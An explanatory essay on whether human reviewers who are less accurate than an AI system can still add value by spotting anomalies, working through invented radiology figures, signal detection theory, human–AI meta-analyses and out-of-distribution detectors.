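# Anomaly Spotting as the Job Left to Human Reviewers Who Are Less Accurate Than the System They Review

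## What is left for a reviewer when the system is usually right?

Many organisations now let software make or propose decisions that professionals used to make alone, and keep a person to review them. The reviewer can accept the system's output, question it, or override it with her own decision. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems and lists anomalies among the things an overseer should be able to detect. The value of review is clear when the reviewer is a better judge than the system, but less clear once the system makes fewer mistakes than she does. One common proposal is that she stop re-judging ordinary cases and instead watch for signs that a case is not ordinary.

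*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its framework for human oversight with a radiologist who looks for acute haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on head CT scans. Software highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides quickly what to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that on ordinary scans the software is right 95% of the time and she is right 88% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 158 of every 1,000 scans, and the software will be right in 114 of those. If she always goes with her own reading, she will correct 44 of the software's errors and add 114 new ones.

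The case for giving her a different job runs like this:

1. On routine cases, meaning cases of the kind that its developers built and tested it on, the system is more accurate than the reviewer.
2. The developers measured that accuracy on cases like the ones the system learned from, so the figure is a poor guide to cases of other kinds.
3. People have wider knowledge than any training set contains, and they often have information about the case that the system never receives.
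4. Reviewers should therefore leave routine cases to the system and watch for anomalies, the cases in which something makes its usual accuracy a poor guide.

Developers build software that detects bleeds by training it on past scans rather than writing rules for recognising one. They collect a large number of scans, each labelled bleed or no bleed, and a program adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. These labelled scans are the training data. The developers then measure the program's accuracy on other scans that they held back, usually from the same hospitals and the same years. The distribution is the mix of cases, including how often each sort of case turns up, how many patients are over seventy, how many scans come from one make of scanner, and how many bleeds are small. An accuracy of 95 per cent is an average over one such mix. Another mix of the same sorts of case would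 give a different figure, and the 95 per cent is hardly any evidence of accuracy on a sort of case that the mix did not contain.

Failures on rare cases are also hard to see in a system's average accuracy. If one scan in 500 shows a metal clip from earlier surgery, and the software is right on only half of those scans, its overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Anomalies and ordinary errors

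An anomaly can lie in what goes into the system, in what comes out of it, or in the world around it.

A newborn's skull scan is an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input for software trained only on adults. Unless someone has added a check for such inputs, the software still produces a probability that looks like any other, whereas a radiologist sees at once that the skull is a baby's.

An implausible output is one that cannot be right whatever the scan shows. Suppose the software also measures the volume of a bleed and reports two litres. An adult skull holds roughly a litre and a half, so the radiologist can reject the figure without opening the image. In a plausibility check like this, she judges whether the output could be right without redoing the work that produced it.

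Circumstances can also change while inputs and outputs still look normal. For example, a hospital might become its region's trauma centre, so that its patients, once mostly elderly people who had fallen, are now mostly young people hurt in road accidents. Each scan looks ordinary and each output believable, but the system's accuracy was measured on the earlier patients. A change like this, in the cases or in what they signify, is usually called drift when it makes a system less accurate over time. In their radiology example, Gaube and colleagues have clinical safety officers monitor drift while a senior radiologist audits diagnoses. That division seems sensible, because someone reading one scan at a time is unlikely to notice a change that shows only across hundreds.

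Anomaly spotting does not cover the most common mistakes, which the software makes on ordinary cases. For example, it might miss a small bleed in a seventy-year-old whose scan looks much like thousands in its training data. On the invented figures, the software makes fifty errors in every 1,000 routine scans, and nothing distinguishes them from its correct results. Proponents of anomaly spotting don't expect the reviewer to catch these errors, because she could find them only by rereading every scan, and her own readings are wrong more often than the software's. A hospital that adopts the proposal therefore accepts that a qualified radiologist will let through some wrong results she could have corrected, because in trying to correct them she would introduce more errors than she fixed. Reducing these errors is work for whoever trains the software.

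The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Suppose the software gives a 2 per cent probability of a bleed for a scan that shows one so large any doctor would see it. The radiologist has to look at the image to notice the error, which is the same task the software does, but a glance is enough and she is almost never wrong about bleeds of that size. It seems fair to count this as an implausible output. But bleeds vary gradually in how obvious they are, and if she keeps extending the check to slightly less obvious ones, she will end up re-reading everything.

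Gaube and colleagues rank the ways oversight can reduce harm by how demanding they are. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, and the most demanding is synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. Anomaly spotting is an attempt to achieve synergy through handovers, in which the reviewer must notice for herself when to take over.

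### From Fitts's list to Meehl's broken leg

The standard starting point for research on dividing work between people and machines by ability is a short list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. On this list, machines had the advantage in speed, power, repetitive work, deduction, short-term storage and doing many things at once. People had the advantage in detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing knowledge for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from instances to general rules, and exercising judgement.

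Part of the list is out of date, as Fitts and his colleagues suspected it might be. Software that learns from labelled examples does, in a sense, reason from instances to rules, and the radiologist's software detects faint signals better than she does. People's advantages in improvisation and breadth of stored knowledge have lasted better, and the case for anomaly spotting relies on them. But in their 1951 report, Fitts and his colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They suggested that engineers seriously consider having machines monitor people instead.

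Three years later the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether a clinician judging a patient in his head predicts better than a statistical formula. He first had to argue that the two methods really do compete, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a journal review of his work, covers those arguments in detail. Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist, denied that a rate for a group fixes the chances of any one member. If 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he held, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Meehl sided with the formula, and later research supported him. In his 1996 preface, excerpted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a meta-analysis (a pooled comparison) of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5 per cent of which favoured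 the clinician. This strongly supports the claim that systems do better on routine cases, but it does not show who is better at noticing that a case is not routine.

Meehl addressed this question with an example that people still use. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the prediction.

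The example is persuasive because the leg is clearly broken, a man with a fresh fracture almost certainly stays at home, and the formula could not have accounted for the fracture, since too few people in the data had broken a leg that day. If any of these conditions is missing, the case for overriding the formula is weaker. A man with a headache, for example, may well go out anyway, and the prediction already allows for headaches because people in the data had them too. A reviewer who overrides the formula for reasons like this will do so constantly and mostly do harm.

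The person who reports the fracture need not be any good at predicting cinema visits. Someone less accurate than a system can still improve on it if she has a decisive fact that the system lacks, but she has to be in a position to learn that fact. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which one is deciding, as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. A radiologist whose screen shows only the image and a probability will not find out that the patient had brain surgery last week, however much she knows about brain surgery.

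Sterz and colleagues also write that one of the hopes behind human oversight is that people are better judges of single or unusual cases. But they cite critics who say there is little evidence that people and systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone.

### The tasks that nobody could automate

The best-known objection to dividing work this way comes from process plants and flight decks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that a designer who thinks the human operator unreliable, and so automates as much as possible, still leaves the operator to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

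Some of these remaining tasks are easy for a person, such as recognising a baby's skull. Others, such as spotting rare conditions, are hard for both software and radiologists because both have seen few examples. Bainbridge argued that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts. People recall efficiently what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results. Manual operators would arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system acts on minimal information. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

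This is the hardest of Bainbridge's points to answer. The radiologist needs a firm sense of what ordinary scans look like to notice an odd one, but under the proposal she would stop reading ordinary scans.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge also argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She added that if a computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, a monitor who disagrees with it has no basis for deciding which of them is right, and so has "an impossible task".

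A defender of anomaly spotting can fairly reply that the spotter has to judge only whether the system's accuracy figure applies to this case, whereas Bainbridge's monitor has to judge the decision itself. The spotter may be good at this even if she is worse than the system at the decision, like the person who reports the broken leg. But this reply doesn't address the half-hour limit or the loss of practice, and it assumes that anomalies are noticeable. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until the process is out of control. Software that returns an ordinary-looking probability for a newborn gives no obvious sign of failure, which is the problem she warned about.

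Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, extended these objections to machine learning. Their "control problem" is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident to challenge it. They find four difficulties for the monitor. She may be unable to follow what the system is doing, her attention fades, she comes to trust the system after a long run of good outputs, and her skills go out of date. They argue that the problem arises only with systems that are reliable but imperfect, since people watch a poor system closely and a nearly perfect one doesn't need them. They conclude that people should not be reduced to monitors in high-stakes work. They recommend breaking the decision into parts and giving each part wholly to the machine or wholly to the person, with the machine taking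 only the parts it handles almost perfectly.

Zerilli and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same threshold, but a system can be better than humans and still far from perfect. One of their own examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for a group of 83 legal experts, so it beat the experts but was still wrong a quarter of the time. Anomaly spotting is proposed for systems like this, and for systems that look nearly perfect only on the cases they were tested on.

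The design they hold up as a model comes from New Zealand, where the Accident Compensation Corporation runs a no-fault insurance scheme for injuries. It handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. Under a process it planned to introduce by the end of 2018, software can accept claims but not decline them. The software first checks that a claim is complete, then tries to match the description to a known type of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury. A statistical model drawing on 12 million past claims then estimates the probability that the claim should succeed. Claims with a high enough score are accepted at once. A second model rates the complexity of the others, and the complex ones go to staff, as do claims that were incomplete or fitted no category.

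Zerilli and colleagues commend the scheme for meeting their own design principles but give no error rates for it. It resembles anomaly spotting in that people handle the claims beyond the software's competence, but the software selects those claims, and nobody is assigned to check the ones it accepts. A new kind of claim whose wording resembles that of a rugby injury claim is therefore accepted without review. Because the insurance software can only accept claims, such a mistake results in a payment to someone who was not entitled to it. In the radiology department, the same kind of mistake would give a newborn a wrong score with high confidence.

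## When can a weaker judge improve on a stronger system?

Suppose the radiologist decides the scans she flags as anomalies and leaves the rest to the software. Whether the department then gets more decisions right than the software would alone depends on five quantities. The share of scans that are anomalies is p. The radiologist flags a share h of the anomalies (her hit rate) and mistakenly flags a share f of the routine scans (her false-flag rate). She is more accurate than the software by a margin A on anomalies and less accurate by a margin R on routine scans.

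Scans that she doesn't flag make no difference, since the software decides them with or without her. The chance that a scan is an anomaly and that she flags it is p × h, and each time she takes one over she adds A correct decisions on average. The chance that a scan is routine and that she flags it anyway is (1 − p) × f, and each of those costs R. So:

net gain in correct decisions per case = p·h·A − (1 − p)·f·R

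In a new invented example, 100 of 10,000 scans (1%) are anomalies. The software is right on 98% of routine scans and 40% of anomalies, and the radiologist is right on 90% and 70%, so A is 0.30 and R is 0.08. The software alone would get 9,742 scans right, and the radiologist alone would get 8,980.

Suppose she flags 80 of the 100 anomalies. The software would have got 32 of those right and she gets 56, a gain of 24. If she also wrongly flags 5% of the routine scans, she takes over 495 of them and makes 39.6 more mistakes than the software would have. The department ends up with about 16 fewer correct decisions than it would have had without her review.

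Setting the gain equal to the loss gives her break-even false-flag rate, p·h·A / ((1 − p)·R), which here is about 3.0%. An equivalent condition, perhaps easier to use, is that her flags produce a net gain only if more than R / (A + R) of them are real anomalies, or 21% with these margins. At a 5% false-flag rate, only 14% are.

The possible gain is also small. Even if she flagged every anomaly and nothing else, she would add only 30 correct decisions, because the software would still make its 198 routine errors and she would get 30 of the anomalies wrong.

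The condition is much stricter when anomalies are rarer. With the same margins and the same hit rate, a department where one scan in 20 is an anomaly can tolerate a false-flag rate of about 16%, while a department where it is one in 1,000 can tolerate only 0.3%. The second department's real limit is probably even lower, since people tend to miss more of what they seldom see. Better software also makes the condition stricter. If its accuracy on routine scans rose from 98% to 99.5% and nothing else changed, each false flag would lose more accuracy, and the break-even rate would drop to about 2.6%.

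### How sharply she has to tell them apart

A hit rate of 80% with a false-flag rate of 3% is hard to judge on its own, because a radiologist can raise her hit rate by flagging more scans of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, separates her ability to tell anomalies from routine scans from her readiness to flag. In this model, every scan gives her some impression of oddness. Anomalies look odder on average, but some routine scans look odder than some anomalies. She flags a scan when the impression exceeds her threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions for anomalies and routine scans, measured in standard deviations.

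If impressions of anomalous and routine scans both follow bell curves with the same spread, sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For a hit rate of 80%, z is 0.84, and for a false-flag rate of 3.0% it is −1.88, so breaking even takes a d′ of about 2.7. A reviewer with that sensitivity, shown one anomaly and one routine scan side by side, would pick out the anomaly about 97 times in 100. The radiologist with the 5% false-flag rate does net harm because her d′ is only about 2.5, although she would still pick out the anomaly 96 times in 100.

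Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who look for errors in a system's output. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if it detects errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity or response bias, the tendency to report an error on given evidence. They extend the theory to unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anything can count as a hit. Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring as signal detection, and note that a poorly designed display or too little viewing time can keep an overseer from noticing the relevant cue.

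The radiologist who does harm at a d′ of 2.5 could avoid it by raising the threshold for flagging a scan, without any gain in sensitivity. With these figures, the best rule is to flag a scan only if its degree of oddness is at least 26 times as likely in an anomaly as in a routine scan (26 is (1 − p)·R divided by p·A). The table shows the results of this rule for reviewers of different sensitivity.

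| Sensitivity (d′) | Anomalies flagged | Routine scans flagged | Extra correct decisions per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.17% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 26% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 48% | 0.52% | 10 |
| 3.0 | 66% | 0.48% | 16 |

At a d′ of 2.5 she flags about 100 scans in 10,000, half of them real anomalies, and turns a loss of 16 into a gain of 10. She also misses more than half of the anomalies, which a hospital that hired her to catch them might find hard to accept. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the far tails of the two curves, where the assumption of a bell shape is least safe.

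Meehl's broken leg is an extreme case of a high threshold, because routine cases hardly ever produce a fact that decisive. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also supports a high threshold. It considers yes/no decisions by several judges whose stated confidence is calibrated, meaning they are right 80% of the time when they claim 80% confidence. It proves that any rule for combining their decisions that is guaranteed to do at least as well as the least accurate judge must essentially always follow the same judge, departing only when another judge is fully certain. Otherwise, successful collaboration requires joint information about the judges, beyond how confident each one is. For the radiologist, that means knowing that the software is weak on newborns, not just feeling sure about this newborn.

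A reviewer sets her own threshold, however, and the software can shift it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The three groups who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people working without AI. Their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower on the d′ scale, while sensitivity did not differ significantly between groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different.

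This was a word puzzle with lay participants, and the threshold was for accepting a theme, not for flagging the AI's answer. Still, if the radiologist in the worked example raised her threshold by a similar amount (0.3), her false-flag rate would fall from 5% to 2.6% and her hit rate from 80% to 71%, which would cut her loss from 16 to about zero.

### Which cases she picks, and what she does with them

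The formula assumes that the scans she flags are a random sample of their group, so that the anomalies she catches are no easier or harder than those she misses, and the routine scans she flags by mistake are typical. This is probably false. The relevant margin between her and the software is the one on the scans she flags, which can differ a good deal from the average margin.

Her false flags may well fall on unclear scans where the software is also less accurate. If the software is right on 90% of those and she is right on 86%, a 5% false-flag rate loses only about 20 correct decisions, and she still has a net gain of 4. But she may instead flag scans that are hard for her and easy for the software. If she is right on 80% of those and the software is right on 98%, her false flags lose 89 correct decisions, and her break-even false-flag rate falls to 1.3%.

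Choosing which cases to review can help the reviewer most when she judges the software's output rather than its input. An output that cannot be right is an error, so checking plausibility identifies the software's mistakes directly. When the answer is yes or no, rejecting the wrong answer also gives her the right one. Forty correct flags on such decisions would therefore correct forty errors, a larger gain than she could get by taking over all 100 anomalies.

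People don't necessarily choose so well. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose whether to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. They knew the two were equally accurate on average. For some participants the estimate became their answer, and the others could adjust it.

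Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates. When they could, that share rose by 7 percentage points, but their answers got slightly worse. The average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.04). More importantly, participants adjusted 64% of the more accurate estimates but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, and they made smaller changes to the least accurate ones.

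Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake". That seems right for this task, but participants saw only the nine facts that the model used, so they had no extra information that could reveal that a particular student had done unexpectedly well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that letting people adjust routine predictions reduces accuracy, but weak evidence about anomaly spotting. It also can't show whether the extra uptake is worth the lost accuracy, because the model was no better than the human source that participants would otherwise have chosen. Where a model is much better than the people who might refuse to use it, a small loss of accuracy from adjustments could be worth accepting.

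The formula also assumes that once she takes a case over, she decides it as well as she would alone, which may not be true when she can see the software's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI whose accuracy was 90% at first, then 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the first stage, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI. In the later stages they did better than the AI but worse than their unaided level, and in the last stage they were right only 58% of the time.

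Half of the participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This did not help them overall, and in the last step they did worse than the others (52% against 65%). The sample is small, and the AI always failed in the same order, so it is hard to know how well the exact numbers apply elsewhere. But if the same influence lowered the radiologist's accuracy on anomalies from 70% to 60%, she would lose a third of her gain and her break-even false-flag rate would drop to 2.0%.

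### What happens when people may override anything

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve on systems. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. These figures are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores.

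The radiologist with the 5% false-flag rate fits this pattern. With the software she gets 9,726 scans right, compared with 8,980 on her own and 9,742 for the software alone. A hospital that compares her results only with those she would get without the software will think the arrangement is a great success.

The average combines two opposite results that matter for anomaly spotting. The combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46, where people were better than the AI, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One study in the sample used the same design for several tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. On the photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

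Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who is less accurate than her system may also be worse at deciding when to trust it. In the bird result, a weaker judge did improve on a stronger one, but the weaker judge was the AI, and the people, who were more accurate, decided when to follow it. The radiologist would have to make that decision while being less accurate than her system.

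Few of these experiments tested anything like anomaly spotting, however. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so nobody had told them to leave routine cases alone. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task each side would do. In those, the combination did better than either side alone, by 0.22 on average, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be well below zero.

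An update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Its set of papers is nearly separate, but the result is similar. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the effect against the better partner was −0.35. This time, some division of labour was correlated with better results, but that doesn't show it caused them, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. The paper's example of divided labour is separate sub-tasks, whereas an anomaly spotter splits the work by case.

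Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn. The typical study ran for a single session of about 30 trials and never told participants which answers were correct. In studies that did tell them, combined results were 0.12 above the better partner, compared with 0.17 below it in studies without feedback. This only suggests that feedback helps, because neither figure is clearly different from zero, only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them varied it within the experiment.

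Feedback is especially important for anomaly spotting because a reviewer cannot set a sensible threshold without knowing roughly how often she and the system are each right. Thirty trials would be too few even with feedback. If 1% of cases are anomalies, about three in four random sessions of 30 cases will contain none. Unless the experimenters planted anomalies, studies like these mostly measure what reviewers lose on routine cases and provide little evidence of what they might gain on unusual ones.

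### Costlier errors and second opinions

So far every mistake has counted equally. If a mistake on an anomaly does more harm than one on a routine case, the gain in the formula grows in proportion. At the 5% false-flag rate, the radiologist's review adds 39.6 mistakes on routine cases and removes 24 on anomalies, so she does more good than harm if a mistake on an anomaly is more than 1.65 times as harmful as one on a routine case.

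Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure. Many of the experiments scored only overall accuracy, but in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors can be extremely harmful, and people may be worth including if they prevent some of those, even when the AI is more accurate on average. High stakes alone don't justify including them, because a wrong override on a routine scan can also miss a bleed, so the errors reviewers prevent have to be worse than the errors they cause.

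The radiologist could also flag a scan without deciding it. Suppose she sends each flagged scan to a senior colleague who has the patient's notes and earlier scans, and who is right on 97% of routine scans and 85% of anomalies. The formula now uses the colleague's margins instead of hers. With the same flags, the department gains 36 correct decisions on anomalies and loses 5 on routine scans, for a net gain of 31, compared with a net loss of 16 when she decided the flagged scans herself. Her own accuracy in deciding scans no longer enters the calculation, so she only needs to be good at noticing anomalies.

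The scheme requires 575 second readings, about 19 for each extra correct decision, and causes a delay for patients who may be bleeding. She could flag as many as 36% of routine scans before the scheme stopped improving accuracy, but that would mean more than 3,600 second readings for every 10,000 scans, far more than the senior colleague would have time for.

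## How do automatic detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs, and where do they fail?

The radiologist's hospital could leave the flagging to a detector, software that scores how unfamiliar each scan is, and send every scan that scores above some threshold to a person. Like the radiologist, a detector has a hit rate and a false-flag rate, and if she decides the scans it flags, the same break-even condition applies.

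Most research on detectors concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories.

### How a detector scores an input

Suppose the hospital's software classifies each scan as showing no bleed, a bleed within the brain, or a bleed on its surface. It computes one number per category, called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. This step is called the softmax. The simplest detector flags a scan if its highest probability is low, on the theory that classifiers are less sure about inputs unlike their training data.

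An ordinary scan might have logits of 8, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 2,991, so the highest probability is 99.7%. A newborn's scan might have logits of 3, −3 and −4. The exponentials are about 20.1, 0.05 and 0.02, and the highest probability is again 99.7%. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both scans, so this detector rates the newborn's scan as no more unusual than the ordinary one.

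The energy score keeps the information that the division discards. It is the negative natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which is −8.0 for the ordinary scan and −3.0 for the newborn. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so a threshold of −5 would flag the newborn. I chose these logits to make the difference visible, but real classifiers don't always produce smaller logits for unfamiliar inputs.

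Other detectors use the classifier's features, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the logits. The Mahalanobis method records the average features of each training category and how much they vary, then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average in units of that variation. If one feature typically varies by 10 and another by 1, a distance of 10 from the average is normal for the first and very unusual for the second. The nearest-neighbour method instead measures the distance to the closest training examples. The GRAM method checks whether correlations between features, at several depths in the network, stay within the ranges that occurred in training.

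An ensemble is a set of classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them to agree on inputs like the training data but not on other inputs, so disagreement is a sign that an input is unfamiliar. If three classifiers estimate the probability of a bleed on a newborn's scan at 5%, 50% and 95%, the average is 50%, the same as if all three had estimated 50%. The detector therefore has to measure the spread as well as the average.

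Developers can also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, they add unrelated images to the training data and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the categories for those images. Alternatively, they can add a category for "something else".

A chatbot has no fixed list of categories, so it needs different scores. A user can ask it how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage, but the model generates that percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, and the figure is useful only if answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. A developer can instead ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning, which is called semantic entropy. A program, usually another language model, first groups the answers by meaning so that differences in wording don't count. For example, if a doctor asks ten times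 which antibiotic to give, and five answers name one drug, three a second and two a third, the semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

A model that has learned a false answer may repeat it ten times and score 0 on this measure. A question with several good answers will score high even if every answer the model gives is right.

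### What the test scores mean

A detector's hit rate and false-flag rate both change with its threshold, so researchers usually report two summary figures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The radiologist with a d′ of 2.5 would have an AUROC of 0.96, yet she still did net harm at the threshold she used.

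The other figure is FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. The name is confusing because the field counts ordinary inputs as the positives. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets out this convention formally. The tester sets the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. In the terms used for the radiologist, the false-flag rate is 5% and FPR95 is the share of anomalies missed.

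Both figures depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. For software that sorts varieties of wheat, a grain of rye is a near case and a shard of glass is a far one. The type of change also matters. An input may belong to a new category that isn't on the classifier's list, like an aeroplane shown to software that tells cats from dogs. Or the right answer may still be on the list but the image looks different, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. Software should decline to classify the aeroplane, but a hospital would usually prefer software that reads the new scanner's images correctly to software that merely flags them.

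In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran one of the largest recent tests. They took 3.1 million photographs of small objects, in 444 categories, falling through an industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four groups of foods, such as twelve kinds of wheat, and these correctly classified 93% to 96% of ordinary items. They tested 22 detectors on foods from outside each group and on non-food items such as glass and stones. The table gives the average results for six detectors. OpenMax, the only one not described above, compares an input's logits with the average logits of each category.

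| Detector | Other foods: AUROC | Missed at 5% false flags | Missed at 1% false flags | Non-food: AUROC | Missed at 5% false flags | Missed at 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.88 | 36% | 55% | 0.94 | 20% | 37% |
| OpenMax | 0.87 | 44% | 80% | 0.90 | 36% | 80% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.84 | 44% | 66% | 0.92 | 34% | 58% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 48% | 68% | 0.88 | 37% | 58% |
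| Highest probability | 0.80 | 69% | 88% | 0.86 | 61% | 83% |
| Energy | 0.78 | 60% | 79% | 0.85 | 49% | 70% |

On non-food items, GRAM has a hit rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%. The radiologist who lost her department 16 correct decisions per 10,000 scans had the same rates, so a scan detector that performed like this and left her to decide the flagged cases would lose just as many. A stricter threshold helps here too. At a 1% false-flag rate, GRAM catches only 63% of non-food items, but with her margins the loss of 16 would become a gain of 11. With GRAM's figures for other foods, the stricter threshold would turn a loss of about 20 into a gain of about 6.

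Krumpl and colleagues argue for reporting results at a 1% false-flag rate because a food company can't afford to throw away 5% of its good produce. Using the 1% rate can also change how detectors rank. OpenMax has the second-highest AUROC on other foods, but at 1% false flags it misses 80% of them, more than the energy detector does.

GRAM did very well on the easiest inputs. With a 5% false-flag rate, it missed none of the unrelated photographs and under 1% of the simulated camera faults. At a stricter 1% rate, most of the other detectors missed more than 30% of even these inputs. Some of GRAM's failures are hard to understand. When the ordinary items were almonds, it let through 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, although people can easily tell both from almonds.

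### Confusing hard cases with new ones

A classifier can be unsure because an input is unfamiliar, or because it is ordinary but difficult. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested whether detectors can tell these apart. They trained 396 classifiers, many on data with the kind of wrong labels that hurried annotators produce, and applied 20 detectors to each. They then compared the detectors' scores for unfamiliar images with those for only the ordinary images that the classifier had got wrong.

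The highest-probability detector had a median AUROC of about 0.5 on this comparison, which is no better than chance. Only four detectors had a median of 0.6 or more, and all four measure distance from the training data in some form. None of the others got above 0.55. Better classifiers make fewer mistakes, which raises the overall AUROC, but detectors were no better at separating the remaining mistakes from unfamiliar images.

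Whether this is a fault depends on what the flag is for. If it means only "don't rely on this answer", flagging an ordinary mistake is useful. But an anomaly spotter needs to know whether a scan is unfamiliar or just difficult. She can recognise a newborn and send the scan to a paediatric specialist, but she was supposed to leave difficult ordinary scans to the software.

Zhu and colleagues argued that detectors should reject every kind of wrong answer. They proposed counting an input as ordinary only if the classifier gets it right, and tested this on 45 classifiers. By that definition, the highest-probability detector matched or beat the newer methods. On one widely used network, its FPR95 was 27.5% worse than a newer detector's when all familiar images counted as ordinary, and 16.6% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

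Flawed test sets had also exaggerated progress. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) examined the collections that researchers used with ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. One collection included pastry dough as a new category although "dough" was already on the training list. Another included "basin", whose pictures are often indistinguishable from those in the training category "lakeside". Detectors lost marks for correctly treating such images as familiar. Other collections came from different sources, so a detector could score well by detecting a change in photographic style.

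Yang and colleagues picked 637 new categories by hand from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from, and removed doubtful images. On an earlier test set, the best of the newer detectors had beaten the highest-probability detector by 5.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). On the cleaned set, the same newer detector was 0.3 points worse than the highest-probability detector, and no newer detector beat it by as much as one point. When the task was to catch every wrong answer, the highest-probability detector beat all the newer ones.

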